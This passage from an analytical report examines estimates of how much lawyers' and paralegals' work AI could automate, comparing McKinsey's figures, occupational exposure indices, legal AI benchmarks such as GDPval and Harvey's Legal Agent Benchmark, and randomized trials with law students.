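A lawyer's score probably depends on the cut-off more than the average worker's does. Suppose a lawyer has four equally weighted activities: filling in forms at level 3, checking compliance at level 4.5, studying statutes at level 5.5, and negotiating, which is not among the 13. If activities count fully up to the cut-off and not at all above it, she scores 25 percent with a cut-off at level 4, 50 percent at level 5 and 75 percent at level 6. These numbers are invented, but the demanding parts of legal work are likely to rate above 4, since O\*NET's examples for level 6 include ruling on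 a complicated motion in court.

The 44 percent is also an average for a group of legal occupations that includes paralegals and title examiners, so the share for lawyers alone could be well below the figure they kept hearing. To use invented figures again, if lawyers made up 65 percent of the group and scored 35 percent, and everyone else scored 60 percent, the average would be about 44 percent.

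Newspapers reported the 44 percent figure in different ways. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, a legal business and technology site, compared several reports after its writer heard AI vendors use the figure to scare lawyers into buying. Law.com wrote that AI could automate 44 percent of legal tasks, which was close to the original, but the Observer wrote that it could replace 44 percent of legal positions. For the economy as a whole, Hatzius and colleagues had estimated that AI would fully substitute for only about 7 percent of workers and complement 63 percent. However, they share some of the blame for the Observer's mistake because they put the words "Replacement in Legal and Administrative Fields" in a chart title.

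### An index built on abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored the human abilities that occupations need rather than their tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures, describes their method. They surveyed 2,000 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 200 for each of ten fast-growing uses of AI, and asked whether each use could serve each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. They used the answers to calculate scores for 774 occupations, then rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

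In 2023 they published a version that counted only language modeling among the ten uses, and legal services ranked as the most exposed industry. That is plausible because people in law firms spend their days understanding and producing language, and very little of their work depends on strength or dexterity.

The ranking cannot be turned into a share of work. A score of 1.5 on a rescaled index means that an occupation is one and a half standard deviations above the average, whatever the average is. Legal services would rank first even if AI could speed up only 2 percent of its work, as long as the share was smaller in every other industry. The survey respondents were members of the public, so the scores reflect their opinions of what AI was good for, not tests of what it could do.

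### Newer scores for legal work

The assumptions behind the 2023 figures are out of date. Current models can take in far more than 2,000 words, search the web and work inside office software, so many tasks that required hypothetical software in 2023 no longer do. Yet economists still use the old scores. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of what such measures capture and miss, calls them "an empirical foundation of the future-of-work debate".

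The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a refined index in May 2025 with Poland's National Research Institute. According to the summary in Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, the researchers combined Polish task data with worker surveys and expert reviews, and sorted occupations into four levels of exposure by how automatable their tasks were. They estimated that about a quarter of the world's workers had jobs with some exposure, and 3.3 percent had jobs in the top level. The ILO's announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, described transformation rather than replacement as the most likely outcome.

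Lawyers score 0.36 in the ILO's index, on a scale from 0 to 1. The EUI, a university in Florence, compared this with the scores of other jobs relevant to its own staff: 0.47 for philosophers, historians and political scientists, 0.54 for executive secretaries and 0.55 for economists. It called lawyers the most secure of the group. Felten and colleagues' ranking gives nearly the opposite impression, partly because they ranked an industry, including its secretaries, while the ILO scored an occupation.

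Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the most thorough rescoring in November 2026. They kept the 2023 labels but changed the technology raters should imagine. The labels now refer to an AI agent, as the same team had set out in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). The agent can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and manage email with the worker's own access, but it has no custom connection to a firm's internal systems.

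Mouchel and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as the rater with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each of 18,796 tasks, every model received up to five passages from recent news and research, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation. It had to split the task into two to five steps, judge each step, and choose the label that fitted the steps taking up most of the time. The researchers then weighted the tasks by estimates of how often workers do them. The scores below come from a version in which they also adjusted each model's weight to fit records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

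| Occupation or group | GPT-4's labels from 2023 | Rescored in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Legal occupations, average | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| All occupations, average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Legal work was one of only two major groups, out of 22, whose average score rose. The increase for paralegals, from 0.53 to 0.86, comes from direct exposure (E1). Because an E2 label counts as half a point, a score of 0.86 requires at least 72 percent of the weighted labels to be E1, while a score of 0.53 requires at least 6 percent.

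Some changes in score reflect changes in the rubric rather than the technology. In 2023, negotiating a contract was an example of an E2 task, worth half a point. Under the 2026 rubric, planning a negotiation can be E1, but tasks that depend mainly on live interaction between people are E0. The negotiation itself would therefore probably score zero, even though models are much better at it than they were. Court reporters may have lost most of their points for the same reason, because they work in real time in a courtroom. Legal research can still be E2 if it depends on a firm's own archive of past cases.

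Mouchel and colleagues found that the weight given to E2 affected the results more than any disagreement about what AI can do. They recalculated the number of American workers in occupations with scores above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 | GPT-4's labels from 2023 | Rescored in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in α) | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 (as in β) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 (as in ζ) | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

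Exposure rose between the two sets of labels if only direct help counts, and fell if help from imagined software counts too. How much imagined software should count depends on what the index is for, so evidence about AI can't settle which row is right. A firm choosing tools this year might use the top row, while a law school planning its curriculum might prefer the bottom one.

The new scores may be somewhat low. The seven raters are small models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and Mouchel and colleagues suspect that they underestimate what larger systems can do. The adjusted version also gives half the weight to the most cautious of the seven.

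### Why none of these figures compares directly with 23 percent

McKinsey's 23 percent is the share of lawyers' hours spent on activities that a machine could take over completely. An exposure score is usually an average over tasks, and a task counts when the technology lets a person do it in half the time. The example of a hypothetical lawyer with four tasks shows how much the two methods' results can differ for the same work week and technology.

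| Task | Share of hours | Machine can do all of it? | Exposure label | Hours saved if exposed tasks take half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 25% | Yes | E1 | 12.5% |
| Legal research | 15% | No | E2 | 7.5% |
| Negotiating | 20% | No | E2 | 10% |
| Appearing in court | 40% | No | E0 | 0% |

McKinsey's method gives 25 percent. With equal weights for the four tasks, α is also 25 percent, β is 50 and ζ is 75. The lawyer would save 12.5 percent of her hours with the model alone and 30 percent if someone built the additional software.

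Converting an exposure score into hours requires each task's label, the time the task takes, and the time a model saves on it. For lawyers, the score of 0.432 allows a rough range. If all 22 tasks took equally long and every exposed task took half as long as it does now, the 45 to 86 percent of tasks with some exposure would free between 23 and 43 percent of a lawyer's hours, including savings from software that did not exist in 2023. The lower end matches McKinsey's figure by coincidence. Lawyers' tasks do not take equally long, and one half is only the minimum saving for a task to count as exposed, so a task that a model shortens by 40 percent counts as zero.

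The paralegal score is easier to convert into hours saved, because Mouchel and colleagues weighted tasks by estimated time. If exposed tasks take half as long, a score of 0.86 implies that paralegals would save between 43 and 50 percent of their hours, with the additional software included. That is less than McKinsey's 69 percent, although 0.86 looks higher. To reach 69 percent, the savings would have to be well above half on most tasks.

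Goldman Sachs's figure can't be converted even roughly without the missing formula, and the ILO's 0.36 measures how automatable tasks are, not how much time they take. Hatzius and colleagues compared their estimate with earlier ones in a chart, which lists a 2017 McKinsey report at 23 percent. That estimate covers the entire American workforce, not lawyers specifically.

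## McKinsey's newer estimates, 2023 to 2026

McKinsey's estimate that 23 percent of a lawyer's work could be automated is based on ratings of what machines could do in about 2015. The institute has since rerun its model for several reports. In the newer estimates, much more office work is automatable, and lawyers have moved from one of the less automatable groups of occupations to one of the most automatable.

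### The 2023 revision

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* came out in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. It raised the estimated share of working time that technology could in theory automate from about half to between 60 and 70 percent. It attributed most of the increase to machines' better understanding of natural language, which people need for activities that take up 25 percent of working time.

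Michael Chui said in an interview McKinsey published that the team had used the 2017 method. The new analysis covered 850 occupations in 47 countries with about 80 percent of the world's workers. The 60 to 70 percent is therefore a worldwide figure, and should be compared with the worldwide 50 percent from 2017, not the 46 percent for the United States.

Generative AI made the most difference in knowledge work, which tends to pay well and require a long education. Lawyers' work fits that description, and much of their reading had probably been hard to automate because machines didn't understand language well enough.

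McKinsey also moved its adoption dates earlier. It now expected employers to have automated half of today's work by some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, compared with about 2055 in its 2017 estimate.

### What the 57 percent covers

McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025) estimated that technology could automate 57 percent of US work hours. It divided the hours by whether the work needs physical capabilities.

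| Kind of work | Machines could do it | People still needed | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no physical capabilities | 44% | 21% | 65% |
| Needs physical capabilities | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

McKinsey calls the machines in the first row "agents" and those in the second "robots", using both words more broadly than usual. An agent here is any machine that does nonphysical work, so the 44 percent includes ordinary payroll software as well as the AI systems that most people now call agents.

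Much of the method is the same as in 2017. McKinsey still sets each activity's requirements by how people do the work now. The employment and wage data are from 2024, and the sources now include the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey.

At least one capability changed groups between 2017 and 2025. Navigation was a physical capability in 2017, along with mobility and fine and gross motor skills, but the 2025 glossary lists it as cognitive. An activity that requires navigation but no motor skills would now count as work for agents instead of robots. This can't affect the 57 percent total, but it makes the split between agents (44 percent) and robots (13 percent) harder to compare with older figures.

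The charts give 2024 as the year of the estimate, so the 57 percent figure was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. The estimate covers only paid work, which takes up about 45 percent of people's waking hours.

### Where lawyers ended up

*Agents, robots, and us* gives no percentage for lawyers. It sorts occupations into seven types and lists lawyers, accountants and software developers as examples of the "agent-centric" type, in which agents would do most of the future work. About 30 percent of American workers are in such occupations. The label implies that technology could now automate more than half of a lawyer's time, up from 23 percent.

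The report's economy-wide figures allow a rough check. Of the 65 points of nonphysical work, 23 also need social and emotional capabilities. Machines could do 8 of those 23 points (35 percent) and 36 of the other 42 (86 percent). The next table applies these two rates to the hours that Remus and Levy found on the bills of the largest law firms.

| Kind of billed work | Share of hours | Automatable share | Contribution |
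|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, courts, negotiation, communications, fact investigation, case administration | 47.9% | 35% | 16.8 |
| Analysis, writing, research, due diligence, documents | 51.9% | 86% | 44.6 |
| Total | 99.8% | | 61.4 |

At McKinsey's 2017 rates, the same hours gave 24.5 percent. The new total of about 61 percent is consistent with the agent-centric label, but it is probably high. The 86 percent rate is an average that includes data entry and invoicing, and much of a lawyer's desk work is harder than those tasks. If machines could do only 43 percent of that desk work, half the average rate, the total would be 39 percent.

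McKinsey also ranked skills by how much automation might change them by 2030. The analysts took about 7,000 skills from job advertisements and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model match them to O\*NET activities, producing about 3.4 million combinations of occupation, activity and skill. They checked samples and revised the instructions until the results looked reliable. Negotiation is among the skills that should change least. Writing and research rank in the middle, and McKinsey expects people to keep using them in different ways, for instance by correcting drafts instead of producing them.

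These rankings depend on adoption as well as capability, and adoption in law may be slow. About 10 percent of American occupations, mostly in health care, law and public services, have at least one legally required skill. McKinsey expects faster adoption in the other occupations.

### Why 46, 60 to 70 and 57 are not a trend

The three best-known figures cover different places and come from different scenarios, so their rise between 2017 and 2023 and later fall don't show that machines' abilities jumped and then declined.

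| Published | Automatable share of working time | Area | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46% | United States | Single estimate |
| 2017 | About 50% | World | Single estimate |
| 2023 | 60 to 70% | World | Given as a range |
| 2025 | 57% | United States | Late |
| 2025 | 65% | United States | Early |
| 2025 | 60 to 70% | World | Early |

The early and late scenarios come from estimates by experts, who disagree about what technology can already do. The late scenario presumably follows the more cautious estimates. McKinsey also used the late scenario for the main chart in its European edition and put the early one in a note. Most news stories left out the 65 percent figure, so their readers saw only the lower end of the range.

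On a comparable basis, the American share rose from 46 percent to between 57 and 65 percent, and the worldwide share rose from about 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent.

Even the two American figures aren't directly comparable. In the 2017 breakdown, physical work contributed 17.7 of the 46 points. In 2025 robots accounted for only 13 points, although the physical category had grown from 30 to 35 percent of all hours. The automatable share of physical work therefore fell from 59 to 37 percent. Robots did not get worse, so McKinsey must have rated them more strictly, defined physical work differently, or changed its figures for hours worked. Office work's contribution rose from 28.3 points to 44.

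The overall rise of 11 points combines a gain of about 16 points in office work with a loss of about 5 in physical work. The loss probably has little to do with technology, and the same may be true of some of the gain. The gain in office work matters more for lawyers, who do almost no physical work.

### Testing the 13-point prediction

In 2015, Chui and colleagues estimated that 45 percent of work activities could be automated, and that the figure would rise to 58 percent if machines understood language as well as the median person. Machines now understand language very well, and McKinsey's 2025 figure for the United States is 57 percent, so the 58 percent estimate looks almost exactly right.

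The prediction came close partly by luck. The 57 percent includes the unexplained drop in physical work, which has nothing to do with language. The early scenario would give 65 percent, seven points above the prediction. Office work alone gained about 16 points in the late scenario, so 13 points was, if anything, slightly too low.

McKinsey's analysts also credit recent progress to models that reason in several steps, handle images and sound, and work with other software. An activity that needed both language and reasoning would not have counted as automatable in 2015, even with better language understanding, but it would now. The 2023 report suggests how many such activities there may be, since language understanding was necessary for 25 percent of working time but had been the only obstacle for 13 percent.

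The predicted increase of 13 points was about right for the economy. A lawyer who added it to the 23 percent estimate for her own job would have got 36 percent, but McKinsey now expects agents to do most of the work in her occupation.

### The projection for 2035

The 57 percent figure measures what could be automated. *Agents, robots, and us* separately estimates that employers will have automated 27 percent of current US work hours by 2030, the midpoint between its early and late adoption scenarios. The average for professional services, which includes law firms, is 29 percent.

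*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) extended the projections to 2035. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, reported its central figure, that automation could absorb more than half of US work hours by that year. The next table shows this projection beside the institute's earlier dates.

| Published | Projected adoption | Area |
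|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Half of work by about 2055 (range 2035 to 2075) | World |
| June 2023 | Half of work by about 2045 (range 2030 to 2060) | World |
| July 2023 | 30% of hours by 2030 | United States |
| November 2025 | 27% of hours by 2030 | United States |
| September 2026 | More than half of hours by 2035 | United States |

The base case for the United States now matches the earliest date in the 2017 range. Geography explains some of the difference, because American wages are high and the model assumes employers adopt a technology once it is cheaper than their workers. The figure for 2030, however, fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, despite rapid progress in AI.

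Automating more than half of work hours by 2035 would be fast by the standards of McKinsey's 2017 model, which assumed that a technology takes 5 to 16 years to reach half of its eventual users. If technology had stopped improving in 2024, when it could automate 57 percent of hours, and employers had started adopting it right away, they would have automated about 54 percent of hours by 2035 at the model's fastest adoption rate and about 15 percent at its slowest. The new projection therefore requires either near-record adoption or machines that can do much more than those of 2024. Such machines are likely enough, but relying on them makes the projection a forecast about future technology too.

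### From hours to jobs

Ramírez and colleagues also estimated the effect on employment, which the 2025 report had treated as beyond its scope. In their base case, automation reduces demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) puts the number added at about 41 million.

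In this model, automating half of all hours would remove fewer than half of all jobs because much of the automation only helps people work. McKinsey estimated in a follow-up report in November 2026 that employers would need fewer people for 36 to 41 percent of the automated hours, depending on the workers' racial group, and that the technology would support a person in the rest (Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*).

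The same article estimates that automation would reduce current work hours by 21 percent. This could mean all the hours that machines take over or only the hours that people lose, but the second reading fits the other figures better. If a little over half of all hours are automated and about 38 percent of those disappear, the loss is about 21 percent. That would be about 33 million jobs in a workforce of about 157 million, close to the 36 million in the main report.

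In the model, new demand for work comes from three sources. An aging population and rising living standards increase demand for work that is hard to automate, such as care. Building infrastructure and the AI industry creates jobs in construction and technology. McKinsey also expects AI to create kinds of work that nobody can imagine yet, as earlier technologies did. This last source is the hardest to defend because no one can check a forecast of unknown jobs, but leaving it out would amount to forecasting none.

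Only about 11 million people, or 7 percent of employees, would have to change occupation, because growth often makes up for automation within the same occupation. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how much labor that saves. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, adds that about 770,000 workers a year would have to move to a different group of occupations, 3.6 times the historical rate. Ramírez and colleagues describe all these numbers as model outputs, not measurements.

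McKinsey expects AI to help people in law and management more often than it replaces them. Estrada reports that McKinsey's reason is that judgment, coordination and accountability matter in these fields. McKinsey also expects new duties, such as checking what AI has written. In office and administrative support, which includes legal secretaries, employers could automate about 80 percent of work hours by 2035.

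The 2025 report assigns most of lawyers' work to agents, while the 2026 report assigns most of it to people working with AI, because the two use different criteria. The 2025 classification was based on whether a machine could do an activity. The 2026 classification also depended on whether an employer would then need fewer people, under the assumption that this happens most with routine tasks whose results are quick to verify and whose errors do little harm. In the example that Gioino reports, replying to a billing question meets this test, but changing a patient's dose of medicine does not.

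By that test, many legal tasks are safe from replacement even if a model can do them, because a mistake in a brief can lose a case and finding it takes a lawyer. But a standard nondisclosure agreement is routine and quick to check, so firms may well need fewer hours for it. The test also covers responsibility for the result, which McKinsey's 18 capabilities omitted. However, it is an assumption about how employers will behave, and clients who want lower bills may accept more risk than the test allows for.

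### Headlines and disclaimers

McKinsey has given a similar warning with each round of estimates. In July 2023 it said that "automation adoption is not the same as eliminating jobs" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In 2025 it wrote that the 57 percent figure was "not a forecast of job losses", and in 2026 that automation would reduce labor demand, but "not on a one-for-one basis".

Many headlines left out the warning. The headline of HRreview's *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns* presented a share of hours as a share of jobs, although the article itself explained that AI would change most jobs without eliminating them. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Biggest Losers of AI Boom Are Knowledge Workers, McKinsey Says* (2023) described a loss, but the June 2023 report had found only that generative AI would affect knowledge work more than other work.

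Another figure, 40 percent of jobs, appeared in Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent*, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) put it in a headline with the date 2030. It is the sum of the shares of workers in the occupations McKinsey classed as agent-centric (30 percent), robot-centric (8 percent), and a mix of agents and robots (2 percent). It therefore covers everyone in a highly automatable occupation, including every lawyer in the country. McKinsey gave no date for it, and wrote that people would still have to guide and check the machines.

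*McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job* (Lichtenberg, 2025) went too far in the other direction by suggesting that jobs were safe. The article correctly described the 57 percent as a measure of technical potential, but McKinsey's analysts expected some roles to shrink and wrote that nobody could be certain employment would recover as it had after earlier technologies.

McKinsey's staff sometimes use looser language. Fortune (2026) quoted Anu Madgavkar, a partner at the institute, saying that 30 to 50 percent of a person's work hours and activities "could transform and change" within three to five years. A lawyer who drafts with AI for half the day has had half her hours transformed, even if she works as long as before. Madgavkar's figure is closer to exposure than to automation, so it can't be compared with the 27 percent estimate for 2030.

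The warning has served a different purpose since September 2026, because McKinsey now publishes an estimate of lost labor demand. A journalist who wants a jobs figure can quote the 36 million if they also quote the 41 million. Ramírez and colleagues summarized their interpretation as "mobility, not scarcity," meaning that there would be enough jobs overall, but many of the people who need one would find the move difficult. Only about one in seven of those workers could move directly into a growing occupation with little retraining and no pay cut.

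## Tests and usage data on AI in legal work

Exposure scores depend on what raters thought AI could do. Researchers have also collected more direct evidence by asking experts to compare AI's documents with professionals', timing law students working with and without AI, and counting the tasks that people bring to a chatbot. These studies don't directly measure the share of a lawyer's hours that could be automated, but they can help test some of the guesses behind the estimates.

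### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval*, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals turned their own past work into test tasks. They had 14 years of experience on average, and some had worked at large law firms such as Kirkland & Ellis and White & Case. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that the expert delivered.

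The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results use 220, five for each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabeled answers from a person and from AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model answered every task three times, and three experts graded each answer.

Each model has 45 comparisons for lawyers, but they all concern the same five tasks. If a model went from losing one of those tasks every time to winning it every time, its score for lawyers would rise by 20 percentage points. Graders also agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues chart widely varying results by occupation, but five tasks are too few to say much about lawyers. The average across all 44 occupations is more reliable but less specific to lawyers.

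On that average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the September 2025 paper, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 84.9 percent for that model and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies have released stronger models since. OpenAI has an interest in high scores because it sells the models, although it did publish a 2025 ranking that put a competitor's model first.

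The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 46 percent on PDF files and 14 percent on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that different occupations produce different kinds of files. Legal work is mostly prose, but lawyers usually deliver it in formatted documents, so the plain-text result may not apply to them.

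The test also made the work easier in one respect, because the request contained everything the model needed to know, which a client's email rarely does. In a separate experiment, the researchers shortened the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

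They also excluded tasks that require communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, personal information or a company's own software. The first exclusion alone removes much of a lawyer's work. In the invoices Remus and Levy studied, about 44 percent of hours at the largest firms went to advice, communications, court work, negotiation and fact investigation. The 84.9 percent score therefore applies, at most, to the work a lawyer does at her desk once she knows what the client wants.

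### How much time is left after checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save. In their simplest scenario, she has the model try the task once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's own working time, R the time to review its answer, w the probability that the answer is good enough, and H the time the task takes without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. M was only a few minutes.

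The next table applies the formula to several models. The last two rows assume the same model working time and review time as for GPT-5, and in the GPT-5.5 row, a tie with the expert counts as good enough.

| Model | Answer good enough | Time per task | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 15% longer |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 11% shorter |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 minutes | 57% shorter |
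| A model that is always good enough | 100% | 114 minutes | 72% shorter |

With these review times, a model has to succeed on about 28 percent of tasks before it saves any time. GPT-5 passed that point but saved far less than the half of working time that Eloundou and colleagues required to count a task as exposed. GPT-5.5 would meet their threshold. Even with a perfect model, the work would take more than a quarter of the original time if someone still had to check it.

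The formula leaves out the cost of errors that the reviewer misses. When GPT-5's answer lost to the human expert's, other experts rated about 29 percent of the losing answers as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic. A lawyer who files a brief with a serious error may lose far more than the few hours she saved. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields, and law is surely one of them.

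The review time may not carry over to law either, because it comes from graders who could compare an AI answer with a person's answer to the same request. A lawyer reviewing a draft contract normally has no second version to compare it with, and she may take longer because she is responsible for the result.

### Lawyers against legal AI products

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. The report compared products sold to law firms with a group of lawyers on seven tasks. The products did best at answering questions about a document, scoring 80.2 percent on average.

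Lawyers scored 70.1 percent at finding information in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings, against 55.2 percent for Oliver, the only AI product that attempted the task. Vals AI noted that searching EDGAR takes several steps, with a decision after each. AI systems were poor at this kind of task in early 2025 and have improved a great deal since. Lawyers also did better at redlining, which means marking changes to a contract.

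Vals AI's next *VLAIR* report, in October 2025, covered legal research. Vals AI put 200 questions on American law to a group of lawyers and to four products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Law firms and academics evaluated the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites (2025), a news site about legal technology. The lawyers did better on complex questions that involved the law of several jurisdictions.

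AI was also much faster. Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, reports that the lawyers took 25 minutes and the legal research products took less than five. ChatGPT answered almost instantly.

Vendors' choices about whether to take part and publish probably affected these results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) noted that important companies had stayed away and that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vendors with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published products are likely to be better than average. This selection can't explain ChatGPT's result, though, and the ChatGPT model tested is now several generations old.

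Vals AI cautioned that the report covered general research questions and not other work, such as drafting pleadings. The lawyers and the products also received questions that were already written. In practice, the hard part is often working out which question a client's confused story raises.

### Whole assignments

A research question takes a lawyer less than half an hour. In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released a test of longer work called the Legal Agent Benchmark. An AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce a finished product, such as a report on which of a target company's contracts contain clauses that apply if the company changes owners. Remus and Levy would have classed this task as due diligence.

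Experts wrote a list of criteria for every task in the Legal Agent Benchmark, such as facts to include and conclusions to reach. An agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. In the first results, which Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) published for Harvey in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, the best model passed 7.1 percent of the tasks.

Two independent testers have since run an updated version with 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. On November 19, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first with 20.8 percent. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met, each of which made its task impossible to pass, and this may explain part of the increase since May.

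These pass rates are low compared with the share of individual criteria that the same agents met, which was 96.3 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.4 percent for Astra for Law. Both kinds of figure can be right because an agent with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of a task's 30 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all 30 only 21 percent of the time.

Which figure is more useful depends on how the lawyer works. The pass rate, which resembles McKinsey's all-or-nothing scoring in 2017, is the right figure for a firm that wants to send out the agent's report without reading it. A lawyer who reads the report first could save time even if it misses two points out of thirty. But she doesn't know which two are missing, so she may have to go through the contracts again to find them.

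Artificial Analysis gives an agent no credit for a task if the work contains a "material" hallucination, an error that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Vals AI scored only the criteria. The table shows several models' results from each tester.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
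| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely invented anything and scored about the same in both tests. Four of the other models scored about half as high in the Artificial Analysis test as in the other test. The hallucination check probably explains much of that drop, but not all of it, because Claude Fable 5.2 often invented facts and still scored slightly higher with Artificial Analysis. The testers also used different judges and software, and Vals AI warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

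Both tests use language models as judges. Neither leaderboard includes lawyers, so it is unclear how often an experienced associate would meet every criterion. An associate might also fail many tasks, since even good lawyers leave out points that another expert considers essential. Until lawyers are given the same tasks, a 27 percent pass rate can be used to track progress between models but not to compare a model with a lawyer.

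Running the agents is cheap compared with a lawyer's time. In the Vals AI test, Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes per task. Meta's Muse Ember passed 25 percent of the tasks for 12 cents each. The leading model in May cost about $51 per task. In GDPval, the expert's time to review one answer cost $86 on average.

Several companies behind this evidence sell legal AI. Grupen and colleagues concluded from their results that no single model was enough for legal work, which suits their company's business of building products on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reported that Astra for Law ranked first in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Two days later, Vals AI ranked the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra twelfth on its own version of the test.

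Thomson Reuters has built its own test of CoCounsel, the legal assistant it sells. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the product on 50 complex tasks. Alexander argues that a high score means little if the tasks don't reflect how legal work unfolds. This is a fair point about every test in this section, but Thomson Reuters is not well placed to judge whether its own tasks meet that standard, because it also sells the product being tested.

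### Trials with law students

The tests so far compare a person with a machine working alone. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that tests should instead measure whether lawyers who use AI outperform similar lawyers who don't. Researchers do this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI.

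Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial in law. They had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, recorded how long each task took, and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The students worked much faster with GPT-4 on every kind of task, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

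Schwarcz and other researchers then tested two newer kinds of tool in the paper *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first released in March 2025. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves relevant legal sources and bases its answers on them.

The participants were 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school. Each completed six tasks, including a client email, a contract, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, a few unusually fast students could not make one tool look better than it was. For any single task, though, only about 42 students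 used each tool.

Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 mostly had not done. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. The gains were largest in complex tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter.

A 100 percent rise in productivity halves the time needed for the same work. If the whole gain had come from speed, the students would have needed 25 to 58 percent less time with o1-preview and 28 to 53 percent less with Vincent. Some of these tasks would therefore meet Eloundou and colleagues' threshold of a 50 percent reduction in time and others would not, although language models could help with all of them.

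Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more hallucinations, such as nonexistent cases. Those who used Vincent had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. This fits how the tools work, since Vincent quotes from a database and so has less opportunity to make up a source. The results also show that people in a hurry don't reliably catch a model's errors.

Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on a later trial of about 100 students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. Students who had used AI in the early stages understood the underlying legal principles no worse afterward. The researchers also found that recent tools produced better work than earlier ones, so current models would probably produce larger gains than those measured in 2025.

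The trials' implications for practicing lawyers are less clear. An experienced lawyer may write a routine letter so quickly that AI saves her little time, and the GPT-4 trial suggests that skilled people gain less in quality. But she would notice a wrong answer sooner than a student would, and so spend less time checking.

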